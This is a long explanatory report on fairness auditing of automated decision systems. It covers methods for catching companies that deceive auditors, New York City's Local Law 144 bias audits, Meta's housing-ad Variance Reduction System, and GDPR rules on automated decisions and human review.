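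The researchers simulated a company whose income model had an impact ratio of 0.24. The company could pass the four-fifths rule by reversing 32% of the model's refusals of women. They report a 70% chance of catching the company with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. That figure is hard to reconcile with their formula, which implies that the auditor would almost always notice if 32% of the cross-checked answers were false. The false share may have been much smaller, since only women's refusals changed. Either way, an imperfect second source can be useful. More cross-checks improve detection but leave fewer queries for measuring the gap between women and men.

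The auditor must measure the errors in her matching without the company's help. If she accepts the company's claim that the matching fails 12% of the time, she will expect about 15 mismatches, so the 14 produced by a dishonest company will not make her suspicious. The paper proves that a company that can influence this error rate can hide any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. It compares the problem to the need for independence in financial auditing.

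The test assesses fairness and honesty separately, so a regulator can penalise a company for deceiving an auditor as well as for discriminating. But it detects only differences between the two sources. Comparing Meta's ad library with its platforms would not have exposed the company's tactic in Japan, because Meta deleted the scam advertisements from both. A company might also recognise an auditor posing as an ordinary user and give her the same false answers as in the other source.

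Public decisions are much easier to compare than private ones. An auditor can read a social network's pages, but she needs volunteers or test applications to learn what a bank told its customers. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data from TikTok's official data interface and what its public interface showed. Either technical faults or deception could cause such discrepancies, so they warrant further investigation.

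### Hiding which answers count

An auditor can also plant verification queries in the audit set. These are cases for which she already knows the decision a customer would get, so a different answer in the audit exposes the company. If m of n answers are false and she can verify k at random, her chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

If two of 400 answers are false and an auditor can verify 40, the probability that she misses both is (360/400) × (359/399), or 81%, so she has a 19% chance of catching at least one. The table gives the exact chances for other cases.

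| False answers, of 400 | Chance of detection with 10 verified | Chance of detection with 40 verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 19% |
| 30 | 55% | 96% |
| 40 | 66% | 99% |

A company only one point over the permitted gap is in the top row and will probably escape detection, while the employer with the 20-point gap is in the second row. These figures assume the company cannot recognise the verification queries. If it can recognise one in five, the 19% falls to about 15%.

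Verified cases are expensive to collect. Godinot and colleagues (2026) suggest crowdsourcing some of the answers or getting them from the company's public service. Crowdsourcing can establish the right answer but not what the company tells its customers, so a company with an inaccurate model could fail a check against crowdsourced answers without deceiving the auditor.

Their protocol makes each verified case more useful by hiding which cases the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 people, and the company must provide and commit to an answer for each person. The auditor then looks up the 400 answers she wants using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching items from a database without its owner learning which ones. Each lookup took about 0.12 seconds in a database of one gibibyte. The auditor sees no more answers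 than in an ordinary audit, but the company can no longer falsify only the ones she checks.

The improvement is modest for the employer with the 20-point gap. If it falsified 7.5% of the candidate set, the same share as in an ordinary audit, the gap across all 2,000 people would be exactly five points, and the gap in a random sample of 400 would exceed the limit about half the time. To be safer, the employer could remove the gap completely by falsifying 200 answers, or 10%. If the auditor verified ten cases, its chance of finding at least one false answer would then rise from about 55% to 65%.

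Random variation can also make an honest company fail an audit. Suppose a company selects half of each group and the auditor samples 200 people from each. Even with no gap in the full candidate set, the sample would show a gap above the five-point limit in about a quarter of audits. The auditor would need a larger sample or a looser limit to reduce these errors.

Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates on three datasets for a company that wanted to hide half of its gap. The table assumes that there are 50 verification queries and that the company can recognise one in five of them.

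| Data and groups compared | True gap, in points | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection with a hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida reoffending, by race | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
| Florida reoffending, by sex | 14.8 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection rates were often about twice as high with a hidden audit set, but this depends heavily on the set-up. The permitted gap was half the true gap, and the researchers assumed that a company facing a hidden audit set would try to remove the gap completely. It therefore had to falsify twice the share of answers that it would in an ordinary audit. If an employer had to hide 15 points of a 20-point gap to pass an ordinary audit, removing the whole gap would increase its share of false answers by only a third.

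The hate speech result was poor because the gap was tiny and one language group made up only 8% of the cases. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately to avoid such imbalances. They also acknowledge that because a company can see the candidate set, it can still falsify its answers throughout. Only the verification queries link those answers to the decisions customers get, so hiding the audit set is of little use without these queries.

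### When some auditors are dishonest

All these methods depend on an honest auditor. An auditor who works for the company, or hopes to be hired again, may prefer a favourable result. Splitting an audit among several organisations reduces reliance on any one of them. It also helps when hospitals, employers and campaign groups may each have only a few sensitive cases, which they cannot share.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes Auditopus, a system for joint audits of language models. Each auditor submits its own cases to the model and shares only four counts: how many people from each of two groups it asked about, and how many in each group got a positive decision. The auditors add up these counts to calculate the overall gap in positive decision rates between the groups. Averaging their separate gaps would be unreliable, because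 an auditor with few cases from one group can get an extreme result.

Adding up the auditors' counts is accurate if everyone is honest but very easy to abuse. On a dataset of online comments, the model flagged 21% of those mentioning Christians as toxic and 44% of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of 23 percentage points. When two dishonest auditors joined 20 honest ones and submitted invented counts, the estimated gap fell below the permitted five points. No one could tell the invented counts from those of an honest auditor with an unusual collection of cases.

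Biswas and colleagues therefore spread the audit over many rounds and compare each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones. An honest auditor draws random cases from the same collection each time, so its figures vary only by chance. A dishonest auditor who keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out the honest ones will report figures that don't fit its own history. The system measures this misfit, S, in standard deviations, up to a maximum of 8, and gives the new counts a weight of

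1 / (1 + S)².

Counts one standard deviation from the auditor's history get a weight of 1/4, and those eight or more away get 1/81, about a twentieth as much. No one has to decide that an auditor is lying, and an honest auditor with unusual cases loses little influence as long as its counts are consistent.

The main results come from a test in which a language model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. One to 19 dishonest auditors joined 20 honest ones. The table shows the share of audits the unfair model passed.

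| True gap between the sexes | No defence | Median of the auditors' rates | Auditopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| All audits | 97% | 24% | 3% |

Taking the median is a standard protection against extreme reports, but it can discard the unusual cases that make a joint audit representative. Even with no dishonest auditors, the model with the 15-point gap passed the median-based audit in 15% of runs. Auditopus was least reliable on the model with the 6-point gap, because the estimate had to shift by only about one point for the model to pass. With 19 dishonest auditors, that model passed in 20% of runs.

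These results apply to dishonest auditors that each colluded with the company but not with one another, and that adjusted their counts every round. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor that lies consistently can evade checks based on past reports, though it can then no longer respond to honest counts as they arrive. They also assume that the company answers the auditors truthfully because the auditors' cases look like ordinary traffic. Auditopus therefore does not protect against false answers from the model itself.

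### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Companies often refuse to hand over a model because competitors could copy it. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it. The company first makes a commitment, a cryptographic record that hides the model but lets others detect whether the company later replaces it.

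*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to neural networks. It certifies individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar cases alike. Each proof concerns one decision rather than a lender's average customer, so a refused applicant could check her own case.

The proofs were slow even for tiny models. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that they took about four minutes per decision for a network with 130 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. *Certified but Private* (2026) explains that the system lists every possible pattern of activity among the network's artificial neurons, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the network's size.

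OATH lets a company prove group fairness while keeping most of the work away from the customer. The company commits to a model and proves that its demographic parity gap is within a limit on a chosen dataset. Each time a customer gets a decision, the customer's software sends the auditor a sealed record of the application and the answer. The company must later prove that the gap among these real decisions was also within the limit. The auditor checks a random sample of the records to confirm that they are genuine and that the answers came from the committed model.

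This would catch the lender who switched to a discriminatory model after its audit. It also discourages the company from choosing a flattering dataset for the first proof, because the later proof uses real customers' data. Not every earlier system had both protections. Confidential-PROFITT, for example, proved only that a company had trained a decision tree by a fair procedure. The company could still have picked training data on which the tree looked fair.

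| System | What the company proves | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One decision meets a standard of individual fairness | About 4 minutes per decision while the customer waits (130 parameters) |
| OATH | The gap between groups is within a limit among real customers | 0.23 seconds while the customer waits, then up to 9.7 seconds per decision in the later audit (42.5 million parameters) |
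| FairZK | The model's unfairness is below a calculated limit | 343 seconds for one proof (47 million parameters) |

*FairZK* (2025) calculates its limit from the model's parameters and summary information about the people the model will be used on, so it does not need a specific dataset. The times in the table are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. They do show that size is no longer a barrier for models with tens of millions of parameters, though the largest language models are thousands of times bigger.

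A correct proof can still be misleading if it concerns the wrong data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published proof schemes, covering accuracy and privacy as well as fairness, and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes was sound, but the proofs covered only the audit data, which the company might have seen in advance. In one experiment, a model certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data was right less than 30% of the time on new cases of the same kind. Common statistical tests did not reveal the problem.

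The researchers propose testing the model on fresh data that is independent of the model and its training data, and making the company commit to its model before it sees that data. An auditor who reuses a test set loses this protection once the company has learned much of the set. The researchers judged three schemes resilient, including FairProof and OATH, though Luck, one of the researchers, also co-authored a later version of OATH.

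Even with fresh data, a proof shows only that the chosen statement is true. The interviewing firm could prove mathematically that it invited 20% of each group without revealing that it had picked minority applicants almost at random. OATH's standard method also achieves parity by giving each group its own cut-off score, which in US hiring could itself lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

Such a cryptographic proof requires the company's cooperation. The 2025 paper *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* described these proofs as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted. An alternative is to run the audit on secure hardware that prevents the company from interfering, but Godinot and colleagues point out that everyone must then trust the hardware's manufacturer.

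### Access beyond queries

Many of these techniques make up for the auditor not having a copy of the model. If she had its weights, the numbers it learned in training, she could test millions of cases on her own computer without the company knowing which cases she chose. She would still have to confirm that her copy matched the model in use, for instance by checking that it reproduced decisions real customers had received. Franzese and colleagues say that companies do not allow such audits in practice because the audits would reveal trade secrets, and that privacy law may forbid the release of training data in fields such as medicine.

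Decision logs would often be more useful than model weights because they record what happened to real applicants, including any changes staff made to the model's recommendations. Logs would expose the lender who approved the 400 women in the audit and refused the other 400. But the company writes its own logs and could omit or alter entries. Records that customers send directly to an auditor, as in OATH, are harder to falsify.

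Training data and development records help explain how unfairness arose. If nearly all the examples of good employees came from one group, the auditor has a plausible innocent explanation for a model that judges other groups badly. If the records show that the company calculated six metrics and published only the favourable one, she has evidence of metric shopping that she could not have found by querying the finished model. Franzese and colleagues add that a company can dismiss bias found through queries alone as an overlooked bug, which is harder to do if there are internal messages about the problem.

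An inspector with legal powers can demand a company's records, interview its staff and test the system on its premises. Insiders can reveal things an inspector wouldn't know to ask for, and internal documents exposed Meta's tactic in Japan. This kind of evidence is the best way to establish intent, but someone has to keep the records and be willing to disclose them. Protecting whistleblowers makes leaks more likely, but they remain unpredictable, whereas a regulator can plan an inspection every year.

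The EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request publicly accessible data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also obtain internal data to study risks such as discrimination, though the platform may object on grounds such as trade secrets or security. The law does not generally cover a bank's credit model or an employer's screening software, so it leaves out many of the decisions that most concern fairness researchers.

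A legal right to access does not guarantee that auditors get usable data. Godinot and colleagues cite the European Commission's 2025 decision to fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act as a case of a platform not providing the required access. They also cite studies in which the data TikTok gave researchers did not reflect what users experienced. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* recommends that audit rules guarantee access to both the public side of a service and a dedicated interface, which would let auditors compare the two.

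### What better audits leave untouched

None of these defences corrects a badly chosen metric. The interviewing firm could answer every query truthfully, treat auditors and applicants alike, open its files and prove its selection rates cryptographically, and still pass a test of demographic parity. Its decisions were wrong for 16 of its 150 applicants, or about 11%, so an auditor who checked them against a private set of right answers might not become suspicious either. The auditor would expose the firm by using the same set to compare true positive rates between groups.

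Choosing the wrong groups causes a similar problem. An honest audit that checks sex and race separately can miss an employer who hires no Black women, and a perfect proof of the same two comparisons would miss it too. These techniques also cannot repair a biased record of who was suitable. If the auditor judges a company's answers against those of prejudiced managers, she may accuse a fair company of giving suspicious answers and clear one that shares the managers' prejudice.

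| Defence | Deception it addresses | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Private cases with known right answers | False answers that make the model look less accurate | A difficult task, or right answers that show no gap |
| Comparison with ordinary use | Different answers for auditors and customers | A company that recognises the auditor or influences the matching |
| Verification queries and a hidden audit set | False answers limited to the audited cases | Too few verified cases, or an unrepresentative candidate set |
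| Several auditors, each checked against its own history | Invented results from a dishonest auditor | Consistent lies, or a true gap close to the limit |
| Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Switching models, or false claims about results | Test data known in advance |
| Weights and decision logs | A special model or special treatment for the audit | An outdated copy, or altered logs |
| Development records, inspections and whistleblowers | Metric shopping and deliberate concealment | Missing records, or staff who stay silent |

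## Do legally required bias audits and fairness measures change outcomes?

A bias audit helps the people judged by a system only if someone acts on the results. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that many US employers met their legal duties not to discriminate largely on paper. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work without telling employers which steps to take. Employers responded with visible procedures, such as anti-harassment policies and grievance hearings, which personnel managers and lawyers presented as what the law required. Judges saw the same procedures in case after case and came to accept them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

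Edelman calls this symbolic compliance, meaning policies and procedures that signal obedience to a law but have little effect on practice. In her book *Working Law* (2016), she identified conditions that favour it: a vague law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants who tell organisations what the law means.

Edelman's main evidence is a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, which she studied with Krieger and other colleagues in *When organizations rule* (2011). Judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time, especially when the plaintiffs had little clout. In harassment law, for example, an employer has been able since 1998 to defend itself against some claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to complain through its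 procedure. An employee who was afraid to complain can therefore lose her case partly because the procedure exists.

The main criticism of Edelman's account is that it does not explain when a procedure is only symbolic. One firm's grievance hearings may protect managers while another's get harassers dismissed, and a judge's opinion seldom contains enough evidence to tell the two apart. Counting the opinions in which judges deferred to such procedures does not measure how workers fared. Scholars who broadly agree with Edelman accept that these procedures sometimes reduce inequality, and they have asked when they do.

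### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is a good test of her account. It took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

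For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Including the combinations guards against fairness gerrymandering by race and sex, but the law requires no figures on age, disability or pregnancy. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. An employer with 200 applicants for a job might interview only the 20 with the highest scores.

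| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 0.92, though members of group B are only a third as likely to get an interview.

Publishing a ratio of 0.33 would also have been lawful, because the law sets no minimum ratio. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers need not act on the results under the city's guidance. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but Local Law 144 requires employers only to measure and publish the ratios and give notice.

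Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and reject the same people, yet one could avoid the audit by describing the score as one of several equally weighted factors. Applicants can't check that description, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge it.

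### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The students found no audit for 95% of the employers, but the researchers list several possible explanations other than breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find it. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, since the law lets employers send notices to applicants individually.

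Some of the explanations on the list would be violations. For example, an employer may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from those that lawfully published nothing. The share that broke the law by not publishing an audit could therefore be anywhere from zero to 95%, and the survey data cannot narrow that range. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

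A few employers may have no audit because the law led them to stop using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers did so even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody has to audit the people who read applications instead.

Employers who use the tools have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. One violation fined at the maximum rate of $1,500 a day for a year would cost $547,500, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring such a case. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish bad results.

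New York's experience differs from the pattern Edelman described, even though the law meets all three of her conditions. Its scope is vague, it requires no particular result, and a new industry of auditors interprets it. But the employers Edelman described widely adopted grievance procedures, partly because these helped them in court. New York's employers get no such benefit from an audit, and most of those in the survey displayed nothing. None of the studies discussed here reports a judge accepting a published audit as evidence that an employer did not discriminate.

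### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, though more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, not all of which falls under the law.

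Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues had collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. These findings are compatible because the reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if 4% of ratios are low, the average report has about one. Neither figure describes hiring software in general, since employers with poor results may have been less likely to publish.

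Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants did not state their group, its true selection rate must lie between

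s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x),

if all x of them belong to that group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

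By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

An employer can also publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and the pymetrics study showed how pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain the same results for tools from the vendor HireVue. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which tend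 to be similar for all groups whatever the real tool does.

Most of these practices are probably lawful. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can even exclude particular time periods if it discloses this, which leaves considerable room for metric shopping.

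Some companies claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is fairwashing in the broad sense. The law makes it easier by requiring an audit without defining what it means to pass one.

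The law gives applicants little practical help. It includes no general right to a human alternative, so someone who dislikes a tool can usually only decline to apply. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the *Null Compliance* study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These instances are not proven violations, but the difference suggests that the city was missing problems that another public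 body could find.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Relying on complaints was always likely to work badly, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, or whether the law covers that software, has nothing specific to complain about.

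The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But the city has since given more resources to the agency that enforces the law. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450, and that in September 2026 the agency announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. It lists Local Law 144 among the agency's powers over algorithms. The agency's biggest recent success, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about workers' pay.

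The mayor has also proposed a law that would let individuals sue over unfair or unlawful business practices, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If the law covers hiring software, applicants would no longer have to wait for the agency to act, but they would still need to find out that an employer had used such software.

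### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta settled US Justice Department claims that it had delivered housing ads in a discriminatory way. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it. Earlier research had found that this selection could be skewed by race and sex even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. Under the settlement, Meta had to meet a numerical target and built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see each housing ad with those eligible to see it.

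The system counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on someone's screen. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that eligible users received over the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is

½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

If the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, and an ad's impressions go 60% to men and 40% to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Automatic auctions decide which ads each user sees. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids in these auctions to bring its audience closer to the eligible ratios.

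The settlement requires that, among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% have a variance by sex below 10% and 81% have a variance by estimated race below 10%. An outside reviewer checks compliance every four months, but Meta proposed the reviewer and pays it. Meta also supplies the figures, so the reviewer can check Meta's calculations far better than the underlying data.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of ads for things like golf, hair products and university courses. The ads in each pair were identical except that one was labelled as a housing ad to switch the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with a target audience balanced by race and sex.

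Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to test it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The improvement by race is somewhat less certain than these figures suggest. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to a baseline calculated from their own results. But the system did make the ads' audiences more alike, as one would expect if it was working.

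On average, ads also reached 9.82% fewer people with the system on, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These are largely the same finding, since reaching about 10% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, fewer people in both of the compared groups saw it. Philosophers call this levelling down, where groups become more equal because the better-off group loses while the worse-off group gains nothing.

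An experiment by Imana and colleagues suggests that Meta could have met its targets without this loss. They split the same $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. However, running separate housing campaigns by race might raise legal problems, much as separate cut-off scores do in hiring.

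Meta could also meet the targets in ways that do little for people looking for a home. The targets count impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced by sex. They also count every ad above the minimum size equally, so Meta could in principle exempt the largest ones. The target for race lets 19% of ads miss the limit. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, and they assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The researchers do not claim that Meta has done this, but they recommend that the reviewer check.

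The best evidence that the targets themselves mattered comes from ads they do not cover. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads but published no targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled their hair product ad as a housing ad, Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, compared with 60% to 65% when the system was off. The test used only one ad shown to three audiences, but the company and the ad were the same throughout, and delivery came close to the eligible ratio only where Meta had a legal target to meet.

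### Where the law stands

Since January 1, 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI in an employment decision has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic and must notify employees when they use AI. The state has circulated draft rules on how to give that notice. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.33 could satisfy New York City's law by publishing that figure, but in Illinois it could be evidence of a violation.

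New York State moved in the same direction in December 2025, when it amended its human rights law to explicitly recognise disparate impact claims, which its courts had already largely accepted. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department issued a rule that ended disparate impact liability for organisations receiving federal funding, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and employment discrimination the same year. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that the underlying statutes still apply to automated decisions. The federal changes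 have therefore reduced employers' chance of facing a federal investigation more than they have reduced employers' duties.

### The case for imperfect audits

A ban on discriminatory effects is hard to enforce if nobody measures the effects. A rejected applicant knows only her own result, but she needs figures for all applicants to show a disparate impact. This is the strongest argument for requiring audits, even poor ones, and it gets stronger if the federal government stops making employers keep data by race and sex.

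New York's audits have already provided some of these records. Gerchick and colleagues could count low impact ratios and missing data only because the law had forced some employers to publish their audits. Annual audits can also make measurement routine, though the researchers found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some employers had erased the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

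A published ratio can also support a lawsuit. The National Law Review warns New York employers that it is risky to keep using a tool after the data show a disparate impact, or to use one without auditing it. An audit therefore has legal consequences under other laws, even though Local Law 144 requires no action on the results. The ratio is weaker evidence when it comes from other employers' applicants, because a plaintiff must show what happened at the company she is suing.

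The more useful a published audit is to plaintiffs, the more reason an employer has not to publish it. A city could offer legal protection to employers that publish, but if the protection covered the discrimination as well as the disclosure, the audit would become the kind of shield Edelman described. Raising the penalty for not publishing would avoid this, provided the city could tell which employers were breaking the law by not publishing.

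Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before they start using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. This would solve the problem of hidden and overwritten reports, but would not by itself solve null compliance, because employers that considered themselves exempt would still be missing from the register. The city could require those employers to file a short statement of which tools they use and why they believe the law does not apply to them. Investigators would then have specific claims to check, and there would be a record if an employer had misdescribed how it uses a score.

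## When do human review and rights assessments protect people only on paper?

Bias audits compare groups, so they do little for a person whose own case a system gets wrong. Fair legal process is meant to prevent and correct individual mistakes. People get reasons for a decision, so they can tell whether to contest it, and a hearing where they can supply facts the official lacks. Someone with the power to correct errors must then consider what they said. Officials must also follow existing rules instead of inventing new ones for the case, which limits arbitrary power.

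Some people value fair process because it makes decisions more accurate. On that view, a hearing that never changes anything is a waste of time. Others think that a person deserves an answer from those who exercise power over her, whether or not it changes the result. For them, such a hearing may still be worth holding, but only if the official could have decided otherwise.

Fair process is part of the rule of law, but legal philosophers disagree about what else the rule of law includes. On a formal account, laws must be public, clear, stable and forward-looking, and officials and independent courts must apply them as written. Joseph Raz defended this view in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) and accepted that a state could satisfy it while denying human rights. On a substantive account, which the British judge Tom Bingham defended in *The Rule of Law* (2010), the law must also protect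 fundamental rights. A clear, published rule that ended benefits for anyone who missed one appointment could meet the formal requirements but could violate the substantive ones by leaving people destitute.

An agency that completes every required form but has no legal authority for its decisions violates the rule of law even on the formal account.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention,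 give their point of view and contest the decision.

Companies can use the word "solely" to avoid the rule. A lender can have an employee approve each automated result and then claim that a human decided. A credit agency can claim that it only calculates a score and that the bank makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA made the second claim after a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

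In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that only the bank makes the decision on a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with such a determining role is itself an automated decision, even if another company issues the refusal. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it would not know how the agency had calculated it.

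The court considered how banks used the score rather than what the companies called it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling therefore rests on a factual finding about banks' behaviour. A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers is probably relying on the score strongly enough, but the court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether a bank that refuses 80% is too. A bank could also lower its refusal rate by approving a few low scorers it was happy to lend to anyway. The case did not concern employees who approve every recommendation, though the court's reasoning suggests that their signature should carry little weight either.

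### Do reviewers correct bad advice?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, and others require that staff be free to reject an algorithm's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that staff should also understand the algorithm and consider other information.

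Green argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. US judges regularly override risk assessment tools, often to detain people the tools recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm to reviewers has not reliably helped, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more.

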